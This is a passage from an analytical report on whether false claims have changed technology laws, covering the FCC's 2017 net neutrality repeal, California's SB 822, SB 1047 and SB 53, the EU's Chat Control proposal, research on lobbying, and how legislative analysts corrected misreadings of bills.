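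When Gizmodo reported that summer that the FCC had no written analysis of an attack, an FCC spokesman called such reports "categorically false". In August 2018, the agency's inspector general concluded that a flood of real visitors and a badly designed system had caused the disruption, rather than an attack, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Internal Report Proving the FCC Made Up a Cyberattack*. There was some unusual traffic, but too little to have mattered. Some FCC managers had known that Oliver might cover the subject but had not told the computer staff.

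The inspector general described the published account as "at best" a "rush to judgment", which is milder than Gizmodo's "made up" but does not rule it out. Investigators suspected that three officials had lied to Congress and referred the case to the Justice Department, but prosecutors declined to bring charges. In *Chairman Pai Statement On Office Of Inspector General Report*, Pai blamed Bray for giving him inaccurate information and mentioned that the previous administration had hired Bray. The report partly supports Pai, because it found that managers and staff had mischaracterized the event to his office. It also raises the question of why he never asked for the analysis. Fortune (2018) noted that the agency had had ample time to investigate the matter itself. A friend who spoke for Bray said that Bray never heard from the investigators.

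The false account misrepresented a wave of real public support for the rules as a crime, though it did not concern what the rules contained. In his response, Wyden claimed without offering evidence that Americans were already paying more for streaming because of the repeal, which had taken effect only two months earlier.

### California's SB 822

Scott Wiener, who later wrote the AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53, introduced SB 822 in 2018 to replace the federal rules with state ones. The Senate passed it 23–12. *State Senate Passes Senator Wiener's Net Neutrality Bill*, from his office, described it as restoring the 2015 protections. The bill went somewhat further by setting fixed limits on zero-rating, which the FCC had judged case by case.

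In June the Assembly's communications committee, led by Miguel Santiago, a Los Angeles Democrat, removed several of the strongest provisions, including those limits. Wiener complained of protections "gutted from the bill" but kept it alive, hoping to restore them, SCVNews (2018) reported. "Gutted" was a little strong, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 822* (2018), an analysis written for the next hearing, lists bans on blocking and slowing lawful content that were still in the text. Wiener and Santiago then agreed on a compromise that brought back the strong version, according to KQED.

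As the Assembly prepared to vote in late August, Californians received automated calls warning that the bill "could increase your cellphone bill by $30 a month and slow down your data". Vice reported that the Civil Justice Association of California paid for the calls, and that they named a nonprofit, the Congress of California Seniors. The Register (2018) found that the association represented large corporations, and that AT&T and Verizon were the two biggest members of the seniors' group.

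The warning about phone bills had an argument behind it, although The Register dismissed it as nonsense. USTelecom had told legislators that providers would pass their costs on to customers, according to Courthouse News, and limits on zero-rating could make some people pay for data they had been getting free. AT&T ended its sponsored data plans in 2021 and blamed the California law. But the call did not explain its $30 figure, and most customers did not depend on such plans. The warning about slower data was worse, because the bill prohibited providers from slowing lawful content and did not require them to slow anything.

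Supporters had a misleading argument too. That same month, Santa Clara County's fire department revealed that Verizon had drastically slowed its data while crews were fighting a huge wildfire. Many people blamed the repeal, but Verizon had slowed the connection because the department had used up its monthly allowance, regardless of which sites it visited. The 2015 rules were mainly about treating some content worse than other content. The county argued more narrowly that under the old rules it could at least have complained to the FCC.

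California's Legislature passed SB 822 at the end of August, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on 30 September 2018. The federal government and the industry sued, and the industry dropped its suit in May 2022. Providers had argued for years that broadband was an information service and so beyond most of the FCC's power. Appeals courts have since held that the FCC cannot override state broadband rules where it has no power to regulate, so California's law stayed in place when the industry won the information-service argument in the Sixth Circuit.

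## Have false claims changed what became law?

California's Legislature passed SB 822 even though automated calls had warned people about higher phone bills, and the FCC repealed net neutrality after receiving millions of fake comments on both sides. Neither outcome shows what effect the false claims had. SB 822 might have passed by a wider margin without the calls, and the FCC's Republican majority would probably have voted for repeal even if nobody had commented.

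False claims probably helped change a few clauses in technology bills over the past decade, but there is no good evidence that any of them defeated a bill by itself. It is hard to show that a law would have been different without a false claim, because legislators who hear the claim also hear from donors, party leaders and people with sound objections to the same bill.

### Four tests

Four tests help to separate the effect of a false claim from the effect of money, ideology or a good argument:

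- Timing: the change came after the claim had spread.
- Match: the change affected the clause that the claim was about, and in a way that answered the claim.
- Citation: the people who made the decision gave the claim as a reason.
- Comparison: similar bills that did not attract the claim had a different result.

The timing of a false claim is mainly useful for ruling it out as a cause. The myths about the GDPR, for example, spread only after the EU had adopted it. A match between a claim and an amendment is more informative, but a sound objection to the same clause can produce the same amendment. Politicians may cite a claim as their reason for a change because it sounds better than their real reason. Comparing bills is the closest thing to an experiment, but no two bills differ in only one respect.

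When legislators amend a clause only to state its existing meaning more plainly, they are probably responding to a misreading, since nobody who understood the clause needed the change. Such amendments make little legal difference. Amendments that alter a clause's meaning do change the law, but somebody probably had a sound reason for wanting them.

### The tests applied

For each episode, the table lists the tests that support an effect on what became law. A few of the claims were disputed interpretations or forecasts rather than plainly false.

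| Episode and claim | What changed | Tests met | Evidence that the claim caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTRICT Act, 2023: jail for using a VPN | Sponsors planned clarifying amendments, but the bill expired | Timing, match, citation | Moderate for the planned amendments, weak for the bill's failure |
| SB 1047 amendments, 2024: developers must prove safety or go to jail | Clauses: perjury removed, safety standard reworded | Timing, match | Moderate for perjury, weaker for the standard |
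| SB 1047 veto, 2024: the bill covers startups | Veto | Timing | Very weak |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025: states could lose $42 billion | Vote: the Senate removed it 99–1 | Timing | Weak |
| RAISE Act, 2025: heavy fines for small companies | Clauses: lower fines, narrower scope | Timing, match | Weak |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026: "50 free kills" | Nothing on the threshold | None | None |
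| Sanders's superintelligence bill, 2026: drafted in London | Nothing | None | None |
| Chat Control, 2025: the EU is banning encryption | Clause: governments dropped mandatory scanning | Timing, match | Weak |
| UK Online Safety Bill, 2023: ministers dropped the scanning power | Nothing | None | None |
| FBI, 2017–18: 7,775 locked phones | Nothing | None | None |
| FCC privacy rules, 2017: anyone can buy lawmakers' browsing histories | Nothing: the repeal passed | None | None |
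| California AB 375, 2017: pop-ups, hackers and extremists | Delay: senators shelved the bill | Timing | Weak |
| GDPR, 2017–18: dentists cannot call patients | Nothing | None | None |
| Vermont H.121, 2024: small shops could be sued | Veto | Timing, match, citation | Moderate |
| Net neutrality, 2015: the government will set prices | Nothing: the rules passed | None | None |
| Net neutrality, 2017: the rules cut investment | Vote: the FCC repealed them | Timing, citation | Weak |
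| California SB 822, 2018: phone bills up $30 a month | Nothing: the bill passed | None | None |

None of these episodes meets all four tests. Vermont comes closest because Governor Scott listed small businesses' fear of lawsuits among his reasons, though he also had objections that didn't depend on a misreading.

The evidence that false claims affected AB 375 is weaker than the bill's supporters believed, because most senators voted to move it forward after receiving the industry's letter. The companies that signed the letter were also some of the largest employers and donors in the state, so senators could have wanted to please them even if they didn't believe the claims about pop-ups.

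The RESTRICT Act shows that a claim can change a bill's text without necessarily changing what becomes law. Senator Warner said that amendments would settle the question about individual users, so the VPN claim clearly influenced the drafting. When Congress passed a TikTok law in 2024, the penalties fell on app stores and hosting companies instead of users. The drafters may have learned from the VPN argument, but app stores are also much easier to police than users.

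### The SB 1047 amendments

SB 1047 is the best case for studying whether false claims change laws, because both the claims and the amendments have dates. Y Combinator's letter about jail was public by 21 June 2024. According to the legislative tracker LegiPlex, a committee approved the bill 11–3 with amendments on 15 August. Those amendments removed the penalty of perjury. Both their timing and their content are consistent with the letter having influenced them.

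However, Anthropic had asked for the same thing without claiming that anyone would go to jail for an honest mistake. In its letter of 23 July to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, Anthropic (2024) proposed removing criminal penalties and terms like "perjury", arguing that the bill could achieve its aims without them. It listed this among its minor requests. Wiener said that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024).

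The false jail claim probably still helped, indirectly, to remove the perjury clause. Anthropic blamed much of the opposition on provisions that had little to do with safety, so the uproar may have been one reason it wanted the word "perjury" gone. Dropping the clause was also a small concession for Wiener. Brookings expected the change to make little difference because prosecutors rarely win perjury convictions.

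The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" is harder to attribute. Brookings thought that misrepresentation "likely played a role" in it, and an explanation by the bill's supporters is some evidence for this. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, who then worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote that the new wording recognized that developers could not foresee every harm. That almost exactly answers the critics' claim that developers would have to predict every use of a model.

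But accurate objections explain the details of the amendment better. Andreessen Horowitz had complained, correctly, that the bill never defined "reasonable assurance" in positive terms. Anthropic had suggested that, after a catastrophe, courts should consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether it had taken "reasonable care". The Legislature adopted that phrase and made the quality of the plan a factor. Because the amendment follows Anthropic's request so closely, the request is better evidence of influence than a slogan about the same clause.

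No false claim explains the amendment that Brookings considered the most significant, which stopped the Attorney General from seeking penalties for violations that had caused no harm or imminent danger. Anthropic had asked for that change and for the removal of the planned Frontier Model Division, and the Legislature made both. Anthropic (2024) acknowledged this in a second letter, in August, but still found the remaining division of powers complex. The bill also kept rules requiring cloud companies to identify large customers, which Anthropic had opposed.

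Opposition to SB 1047 mostly persisted after legislators removed the misread clauses, which suggests that those clauses were not the real reason for it. On 19 August the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked Wiener and the Assembly for improving the bill but told the Assembly's speaker that its "underlying construct" still had substantial problems. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance". The bill also lost Senate votes as it became milder. According to the California State Assembly, the Senate first passed it 32–1, but the final Senate vote in August was 30–9. This suggests that the summer's campaign against the bill persuaded some senators, although we cannot tell from the vote whether the false arguments or the sound ones persuaded them.

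Removing a misread clause can also seem to confirm the misreading. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* welcomed the amendments, saying that the state would no longer be "arresting researchers for publishing open source models" and that Wiener had at first denied the bill did this. No version of the bill would have made publishing a model a crime. Opponents could now cite the amendment as an admission, and Wiener could not show that he had only removed a distraction.

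### The veto

Both chambers of the Legislature passed SB 1047 by large margins despite the claim that it covered startups. Wiener had told a committee that people had been using "scare tactics" about tiny startups, according to a CalMatters transcript.

In his veto message, Newsom complained that the bill covered only the largest models, which he could hardly have done if he believed it covered startups. He also had no reason to hide such a belief, because protecting startups would have been a popular reason to give for a veto.

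There is slightly more evidence that the open-source claim influenced the veto. Twelve days before it, Newsom told a Salesforce conference that he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to Fortune (2024). This was a forecast, and it did not depend on the mistaken idea that developers would have to switch off other people's copies. But Newsom could have got his general impression from people who believed that. Fei-Fei Li, whom he later chose to help lead his working group, had published this argument about the "kill switch".

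Newsom's outlook on technology is a simpler explanation for the veto. In the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), Lorena Gonzalez, who represents California's labor unions, said that his favorite word was "innovation". Marc Benioff, the executive who interviewed him at the Salesforce conference, is the godfather of his oldest child. Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month before the veto, so he was not against regulation in general, but he was likely to be wary of the bill that the state's leading AI companies had fought hardest.

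### Similar bills with different results

SB 53 is a useful comparison with SB 1047 because the same senator wrote both bills and the same governor received them a year apart. Few of the claims made about SB 1047 could apply to SB 53, which Newsom signed. Its drafters seem to have learned from the earlier fight. A California State Assembly analysis describes an amendment exempting false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, so the law itself addresses the earlier fear about honest mistakes.

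SB 53 asked much less of companies than SB 1047 had, and Wiener based it on the recommendations of Newsom's own working group, so it would be wrong to conclude that it passed because nobody lied about it. Some small details also follow Anthropic's accurate criticisms of SB 1047. For example, Anthropic asked in 2024 for 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours, and SB 53 allows 15 days.

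The comparison also weakens the veto message as evidence of Newsom's reasons. He rejected SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, then signed a bill whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Perhaps he minded the narrow coverage less than he had suggested, and cared more about what the bill required. The absence of the jail and startup claims from the message is therefore weaker evidence that they didn't influence him. The comparison doesn't show that they did.

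The net neutrality votes are a better test of ideology's influence, because the claims stayed much the same while the FCC's membership changed. Democratic majorities adopted the rules in 2015 and 2024 despite warnings about prices and investment, and a Republican majority repealed them in 2017, citing investment figures. All three votes were 3–2 along party lines.

Ajit Pai voted against the 2015 rules before anyone could measure their effect, so the investment figures that appeared in 2017 cannot have formed his opinion. The figures, though disputed, may still have helped the reversal survive in court, because an agency that reverses a rule has to give reasons that a court will accept.

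In Europe, opponents of Chat Control spread similar warnings in 2025 and 2026, with different results. Governments gave up on mandatory scanning in 2025. The European Parliament rejected the temporary permission for companies to scan in March 2026 but let a revived version through in July. Rejection required more votes in July than in March, so the reversal doesn't show that the campaign had become less persuasive.

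The concession on mandatory scanning is also poor evidence that exaggerated claims change laws. Germany could have refused to support mandatory scanning because scanning on users' phones would undermine encryption, without believing that the EU was about to ban encryption.

### Why most of these bills would have failed anyway

Most bills fail, as most state AI bills did in 2025, so false claims are not needed to explain why a misdescribed bill failed. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 bills fail whatever anyone claims about them. If 50 of the 1,000 attract a well-known false claim that has no effect, about 45 of those will fail. Anyone who studied only those 45 would find that a false claim preceded every failure.

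*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the largest study of lobbying in Washington, found the same advantage for the status quo. It followed 98 issues and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. One reason is that the two sides of an issue tended to have similar resources. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), a paper from the same project, found that this was because poorer citizens' groups often allied themselves with richer businesses.

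One of the 98 issues was a federal tax on telephone bills, which Congress introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Almost 100 groups and the public wanted to abolish it, and nobody organized to keep it. The House passed the repeal in May 2000 with only two votes against, but the Senate had other priorities. A last attempt to attach the repeal to a spending bill failed when the President vetoed that bill for other reasons, and by the next Congress the budget surplus had gone. If a phone company had spread a false rumor about the repeal that summer, people would probably still blame the rumor for the repeal's failure.

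The advantage of the status quo has a second, partly opposing implication, which is that false claims can help a bill's opponents more than its supporters. In a review of the book, the Cato Institute explains that policymakers fear losses more than they value equivalent gains, so defenders of existing policy do well by arguing that change would have uncertain results. Opponents of a bill can therefore succeed with a false claim that only makes legislators unsure, whereas supporters have the harder job of getting legislators to act. The episodes in the table fit this pattern. In every case where something changed, except the FCC's 2017 repeal, the claim had come from a bill's opponents. By contrast, the FBI's director gave Congress the bureau's inflated count of locked phones, and Congress passed no law requiring access.

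A false claim that seems to have killed a bill may have only delayed or reshaped it. The Progressive Policy Institute cites a finding by Baumgartner and colleagues that policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two. California enacted a frontier AI law a year after the SB 1047 veto, and a consumer privacy law nine months after senators shelved the broadband bill.

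Choosing famous cases adds to the problem. Leech and colleagues warn that studying the most notorious examples gives a skewed picture of lobbying. They instead drew registered lobbying organizations at random, giving more weight to the most active, and asked each what it had worked on most recently. Nobody has sampled technology bills this way to see how often false claims precede a change. Journalists and fact-checkers noticed the episodes in the table, usually because a bill had a real chance of passing and powerful opponents. Those opponents would have used true arguments against it as well, so such cases make false claims look more effective than they are.

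The selection could also hide some effects. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, a study of three state legislatures, quotes Baumgartner and colleagues' complaint that researchers focus on issues that are well publicized or reach the last stages of the legislative process. A false claim that persuades one committee chair not to schedule a hearing leaves almost no record. The unsigned documents about extremists and AB 375 became public because EFF obtained them, and other lobbyists have presumably circulated similar documents that stayed private.

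### Do agencies respond to mass comments?

Most specialists doubt that mass comment campaigns, honest or fake, have much direct effect on regulations, because federal agencies are supposed to decide on the facts and the law, while legislators can vote against a rule because voters dislike it. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research showing that individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information. Organized interests send long submissions that seem designed to fill the record for a later lawsuit.

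Devin Judge-Lord tested the effect of mass comment campaigns in *Policy Influence*, a chapter of his study of public pressure on agencies. His team read comments on a sample of federal rules, grouped the commenters into 256 coalitions, and scored each coalition from −2 if it got the opposite of what it wanted to 2 if it got most of what it wanted. Only 46 had run a campaign that produced at least 100 form letters. The average score across all comments from organizations was 0, but for those with a mass campaign it was about −0.75. Groups may campaign hardest on rules they are already losing, so the lower score doesn't mean that the campaigns backfired. Judge-Lord found little evidence that campaigns directly made success more likely.

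He also describes a study by Steven Balla and colleagues of 1,049 campaigns on 22 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency was more likely to refer to detailed comments than to form letters, and its changes more closely matched the requests in the detailed comments. *When Will They Listen?*, a paper published by the Mercatus Center, looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Agencies made a change more than half the time when commenters wanted only clearer language, and significantly less often when commenters wanted a different policy. A false claim about a draft rule might therefore easily lead an agency to clarify a sentence, as happened with some of the misread clauses in SB 1047.

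Campaigns may have more influence through elected officials. Judge-Lord found that members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a rule when groups mobilized the public, and that coalitions did better when more legislators joined them. Legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, although public interest groups ran most of the campaigns. Campaigns by private interests were also more strongly associated with success. But in his *Conclusion* he warns that groups that choose to campaign may differ from those that don't, so it is hard to tell what the campaigns themselves achieved.

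Based on this research, the 22 million comments on net neutrality are unlikely to have changed the FCC's 2017 vote. The commissioners had already made their positions clear, and the industry's planners wanted the comments as cover for a decision they expected. The emails against Southern California's gas rules could more plausibly have affected the result. Most members of that air quality board are local elected officials, who have to think about voters as well as evidence, and the 7–5 vote would have gone the other way if two of them had switched sides.

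## Do legislative analysts correct the record?

Most large legislatures employ analysts who read bills closely, know their history and can question their sponsors. A legislator who hears from a lobbyist that a bill would jail programmers can check the claim with them. In the two cases examined below, analysts caught several errors but missed or avoided others, and an industry group kept repeating its claim after they had corrected it.

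### Who writes about a bill, and when

The main offices write at different points in a bill's life.

| Office | When it writes | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| California committee staff | Before each hearing and floor vote | An analysis of the current text, with arguments on both sides |
| California Legislative Analyst's Office | During the budget, and before voters decide on a ballot measure | Fiscal and policy advice |
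| Congressional Research Service (CRS) | At any stage, often when a member asks | Public reports and confidential memos |
| Congressional Budget Office (CBO) | After a full committee approves a bill | An estimate of its cost |
| Office of Technology Assessment (closed in 1995) | Usually before there was a bill | Long studies of a technology |
| European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) | From the Commission's proposal onwards | Briefings, and studies that committees request |
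| Brazilian Senate's Senado Verifica | When a member of the public asks | Short published checks |

California produces an unusual number of official bill analyses. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists nine for the AI safety bill SB 1047, dated between 29 March and 21 August 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *June 18, 2024 Hearing Agenda* (2024) shows that interest groups have to send their letters about a week before a hearing, which gives staff a short time to read and answer them.

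The Legislative Analyst's Office focuses on the state's finances, but it also writes the neutral explanation of each ballot measure that California sends to voters. If Alastair Mactaggart's privacy measure had appeared on the 2018 ballot, every voter would have received such an explanation. Voters don't receive anything similar about ordinary bills.

Congressional Research Service (CRS) staff explain what a bill would do and set out the options without recommending any. CRS has published its reports since 2018 but keeps its memos to individual members confidential, so a member who learns from a memo that a popular claim is false may be the only person who finds out.

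The CBO has to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, but most bills never get that far. The RESTRICT Act did not, so no estimate was due while people were arguing about VPNs. An estimate would not have settled that argument, because the CBO estimates a bill's cost to the government and whether it would impose large costs on companies or states, not who could go to prison under it.

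Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technologies before it had to legislate on them. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw it. In 1994 the office published a long study of information security and privacy during a dispute over the Clipper chip, which would have given officials a way to unlock encrypted phone calls. Congress stopped funding the office the next year, when a new Republican majority was cutting the legislature's own spending. The office's studies often took more than a year, so they would have been too slow to counter a viral post. But the dispute over encryption returns every few years, and a study from one round would have been ready for the next. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, now does some of this work.

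EPRS updates its briefings on EU proposals as they pass through each stage, which helps readers to recognize an outdated claim.

The Brazilian Senate goes further and answers the public directly through Senado Verifica, whose staff check messages people have seen about the Senate and reply. For a claim about a bill, they can look up whether the bill exists, what it contains and how far it has got. This works well for rumors about whether something is a bill at all. The Senate's website lets citizens suggest laws, and a suggestion goes to a committee if 20,000 people support it, so a post can easily call something a bill when no senator has proposed it. The service is less well placed to rule on a disputed clause, because it is part of the Senate, which votes on the bill, and either side could accuse it of defending the majority.

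### What the analysts wrote about SB 1047

In the spring of 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called SB 1047 a "catch-22", claiming that a developer had to certify a model as safe before training it. The staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) corrected this in their analysis for a hearing on 2 April. The bill required a developer only to "determine whether" it could certify the model as safe. If it could not, which the staff thought likely in most cases, it could still train the model under a safety protocol.

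The staff quoted both the claim and the clause and explained the difference. This was an excellent correction, but slightly too reassuring, because their own summary also listed a duty not to begin training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

The claim continued after the correction. Three days after the hearing, CalChamber (2024), the Chamber's news service, told readers that the bill would require developers to make a "positive safety determination" before training. It was still repeating this on 9 August, seven weeks after the Legislature had removed that requirement.

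In June, the staff of the Assembly's privacy committee made matters worse by quoting the catch-22 passage in their analysis to explain why the exemption put developers "in an impossible position". The passage ended by claiming that the bill prevented companies from training frontier models altogether. They didn't mention that the Senate's staff had already answered this claim, so a reader could reasonably have thought that they agreed with the whole passage.

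The Senate's staff quoted Scott Wiener's assurance that most startups would have "zero new duties" but did not check it. They did object that the definition of a covered model was unclear, since nobody had decided which benchmarks would count. By June the bill had a cost threshold, and the Assembly's staff answered the startup claim directly in a passage that began "To set the record straight". They wrote in the California State Assembly analysis that the requirements affected only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power, and that only the Legislature could change that figure.

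That was accurate, but the staff also wrote that the bill did not create "exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models", which is a forecast. The same staff were recommending amendments that would have required a startup that crossed the threshold to pay for outside audits.

Two other reassurances in that passage went too far:

- **Licensing.** The staff denied that the bill created a state licensing regime. Developers would not have needed the government's permission to release a model, as Wiener told a June hearing in a transcript published by CalMatters. But under the committee's amendments, from 2028 they would have needed a certificate from an auditor whom a state agency had accredited. Calling that a license was a disputed reading, and the staff presented the matter as closed.
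- **The shutdown rule.** The staff told open-source developers that they could "rest easy". However, the committee's own amendments produced the ambiguous shutdown definition that Andreessen Horowitz attacked that summer, and the Legislature had to repair it in August.

Both mistakes arise because committee staff help write amendments and then describe them to legislators, so they are partly judging their own work. They know what they meant a clause to do and may not notice that the words allow something else. An office that didn't help draft the amendments would be more likely to notice.

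The Assembly's staff did not answer the claim about jail. CalChamber had alleged criminal liability in its April article, and the staff quoted without comment a warning from the Chamber's coalition about "potential criminal liability" among the arguments against the bill. Their summary mentioned the annual certificate of compliance but not that an executive would have to sign it under penalty of perjury. Legislators could find that requirement only in the bill text attached to the analysis. Anyone who relied on the summary would not have known where the claim came from or whether it was true.

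The coalition's phrase was defensible, because lying on the certificate would have been a crime. The bill's official digests, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047*, described it as "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury" until the August amendments. Calvin, who supported the bill, wrote that the amended version "imposes no new criminal liability". Y Combinator's claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse was false, but its letter became public only after the staff had finished the June analysis. Even so, the staff could have answered the claim in advance by explaining that perjury means knowingly lying under oath.

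Senate staff had explained one clause of SB 1047 before a critic misread it. In Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, a newsletter article opposing the bill, the critic claimed that a new state agency would write the jury instructions for developers charged with perjury. In April the staff had described these as instructions for lawsuits by people whom a model had injured. By June the clause was broader and covered any action over a breach of the developer's duties, but jurors were still to consider how good a company's safety plan was and whether following it might have prevented the harm. Those factors would help little in deciding whether an executive had lied. The agency could also only propose the instructions, and the state's Judicial Council could refuse them.

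The staff's corrections had little visible effect outside the Capitol. When the Assembly passed the bill in late August, Fortune (2024) presented the point about startups as Wiener's defense against his critics. Readers would have had more reason to believe it if they had known that committee staff had written much the same thing in June.

### The European Parliament's study of Chat Control

Parliament's civil liberties committee asked for a second opinion on the proposal that critics call Chat Control 2.0. According to the European Parliament's *Complementary Impact Assessment on CSAM proposal* (2023), it did so because of worries about fundamental rights and because the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, had criticised the one for this proposal. EPRS commissioned the study from a team at the consultancy Ecorys and several universities. The team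 worked on it from December 2022 to March 2023 and presented it to the committee on 13 April, eleven months after the Commission published its proposal.

The team did not dispute that children needed protection. In the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Proposal for a regulation laying down rules to prevent and combat child* (2023), they reached these conclusions about detection:

- Software could find known abuse images in unencrypted messages with relatively high accuracy, although offenders could alter images to avoid it.
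- Software for finding new images was improving but was much less accurate, and using it on a large scale would produce "a very large number of false positives".
- Software for finding grooming was the least accurate. It would need to understand many languages and cultures, and the technology for that was not ready.

Most of the experts the team consulted expected the number of reports to rise steeply, partly because companies might report too much to avoid liability. Police would then have to sort through the errors, so more reports might not lead to more prosecutions. The team also doubted that the proposed EU center could filter out false reports before they reached the police.

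The analysts concluded that scanning end-to-end encrypted messages would make users more vulnerable to attack and abuse, and that the available tools were too opaque for outside experts to test. They criticized the Commission for discussing encryption only briefly in its assessment, although encryption was one of the main obstacles to finding abuse material.

They also expected some benefits, including faster removal of images, less repeated harm to victims and better protection against grooming. Critics of the proposal who cite the study tend to leave out these benefits. They expected the proposal to have limited effect overall, and thought that compulsory searches for new images and grooming would probably fail the EU's test of proportionality.

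The findings on accuracy are the strongest part of the study. The legal conclusions are less certain. The team wrote that the interference with privacy "cannot be justified", but only a court could settle that. The team was also inconsistent about efficiency, writing that it was hard to draw firm conclusions and then concluding that the proposal would make the fight against abuse more efficient.

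The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, responded the next day in *Study ‘risks decades of progress’ in fight against child sexual abuse online* (2023). It complained that the researchers had not consulted widely enough, which had left "gaps in the knowledge and understanding of the key issues". Its chief executive, Susie Hargreaves, regretted that they had not asked for the charity's expertise and warned that delay could undo decades of progress.

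The complaint about consultation was reasonable, since the charity knew a great deal about detecting this material. But its statement did not identify a factual error in the study. Hargreaves defended the accuracy of the charity's data on known images, which the study had not challenged. The charity also supplies that data to technology companies, so it had an interest in the outcome.

Javier Zarzalejos, the Spanish member who led Parliament's work on the proposal, was disappointed that the study offered no way forward. His criticism was about its usefulness to legislators, who have to address a problem even when every option is bad.

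In November 2023 Parliament adopted a position that matched much of the study. The position excluded end-to-end encrypted messages and limited detection orders to people or groups whom authorities had reason to connect with abuse. Zarzalejos was still leading work on the proposal. The study had covered these points seven months earlier, but others had raised them too. Europe's data protection authorities had criticized the proposal in 2022, and the Council's lawyers warned about mandatory orders in spring 2023. The committee had asked for the study because it already had doubts, so the study probably gave skeptics better evidence rather than changing many minds.

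The study did more to correct the Commission than the public. It gave legislators good reason to distrust confident statements about detection, but it was written to assess the proposal's likely effects, not to address the belief that the EU was banning encryption.

### Do briefings change legislators' positions?

Neither case shows whether legislators would have decided differently without the analysts. Experiments can test that more directly. In a 2015 experiment, Zelizer's briefings on veterans' bills raised cosponsorship by about 5 percentage points. This was an increase of about 60%, because fewer than one in ten legislators normally cosponsored such a bill.

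According to the dissertation that reports the experiment, information had the most effect on bills that legislators were already inclined to support. Accurate information about a contested bill might therefore reassure its supporters but do little to persuade its opponents. In a separate experiment, discussing bills in a group appeared to make the coalitions behind them less partisan.

A briefing from a lobbyist may not work as well as one from a legislative staffer. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) compared the two in the same legislature in 2016, using 16 veterans' bills and 81 of the 99 members of the lower house. They randomly assigned members to the staffer, the lobbyist or neither. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who campaigned on veterans' issues. Each member assigned a briefer was due to hear about four of the 16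 bills, chosen at random, and the staffer and the lobbyist gave the same information in person.

Because every member could cosponsor every bill, the experiment produced 1,296 pairs of a member and a bill.

| | No briefing | Lobbyist | Staffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of member and bill | 1,084 | 96 | 116 |
| Cosponsored | 16.3% | 13.5% | 26.7% |
| Effect after adjustment | – | −1.2 points | +4.0 points |
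| Standard error | – | 2.1 points | 3.1 points |

The adjustment cuts the staffer's result from a gap of more than 10 points to 4, because the staffer's briefings happened to include two popular bills unusually often. Suppose that briefings have no effect, that 50% of members cosponsor each of two popular bills, and that 12% cosponsor each of the other 14. Average support across the 16 bills is about 17%. If 30% of the staffer's briefings happen to be about the popular bills, support among the staffer's pairs will still be about 23%. Camp and colleagues dealt with this by comparing, for each bill, members who were due to hear about it with members who were not.

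The adjusted effect of 4 points is close to Zelizer's earlier result, but given its standard error, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to 10 points. The paper's summary describes the staffer's briefings as influential, but this experiment alone can't show that. It also doesn't clearly show that staffers persuade better than lobbyists, since the gap of about 5 points between the two adjusted effects could also be due to chance. The staffer was apparently Zelizer himself, who had worked for the veterans' caucus, and a researcher who wants the briefings to work may give better ones.

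Camp and colleagues also ran three experiments in a northeastern state, where lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators about education funding and asked them to tweet their support. In the first, 1.4% of those who received a research report tweeted, compared with 2.9% of those who did not receive one. In the second, the figures were 2.4% and 3.4%, and in the third nobody in either group tweeted. With so few tweets, the experiments could have detected only a large effect.

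These results don't show that a lobbyist's false claims are harmless, because the lobbyists in the experiments gave accurate information about bills whose text was already settled. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may matter more earlier, while a bill is being drafted or amended in committee. They also cite an experiment in which lobbyists changed legislators' public positions by taking their aides to dinner, but not by meeting them in the capitol.

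We can also learn little from the experiments about correcting misinformation. The veterans' bills had costs, and business groups opposed one that would have encouraged paid leave on Veterans Day, but there was no false claim for the staffer to correct. Camp and colleagues report that nobody outside the experiment was lobbying on the issue. A senator considering SB 1047, by contrast, had heard from Wiener, trade associations, AI companies and constituents before opening the staff's analysis. A similar briefing on a contested bill could therefore probably add no more than the few points of support gained on a quiet one, and it might add none.

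### Late, cautious and short of staff

The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 1047 is 36 pages long and dated the day before the hearing. The Senate's analysis was slightly longer and came four days before its hearing. Few legislators with other bills on the agenda would have read all of either.

The timetable can be just as tight at the end of a session. The Legislature amended SB 53, Wiener's next AI bill, on 5 September 2025. An Assembly committee heard the new version on 11 September, with a new analysis, and the full Assembly passed it the next day. The advantage of this system is that analysts write about the latest text. The Senate's floor analysis (California Legislature, 2025) described the Assembly's changes, which senators needed to know to avoid repeating outdated claims.

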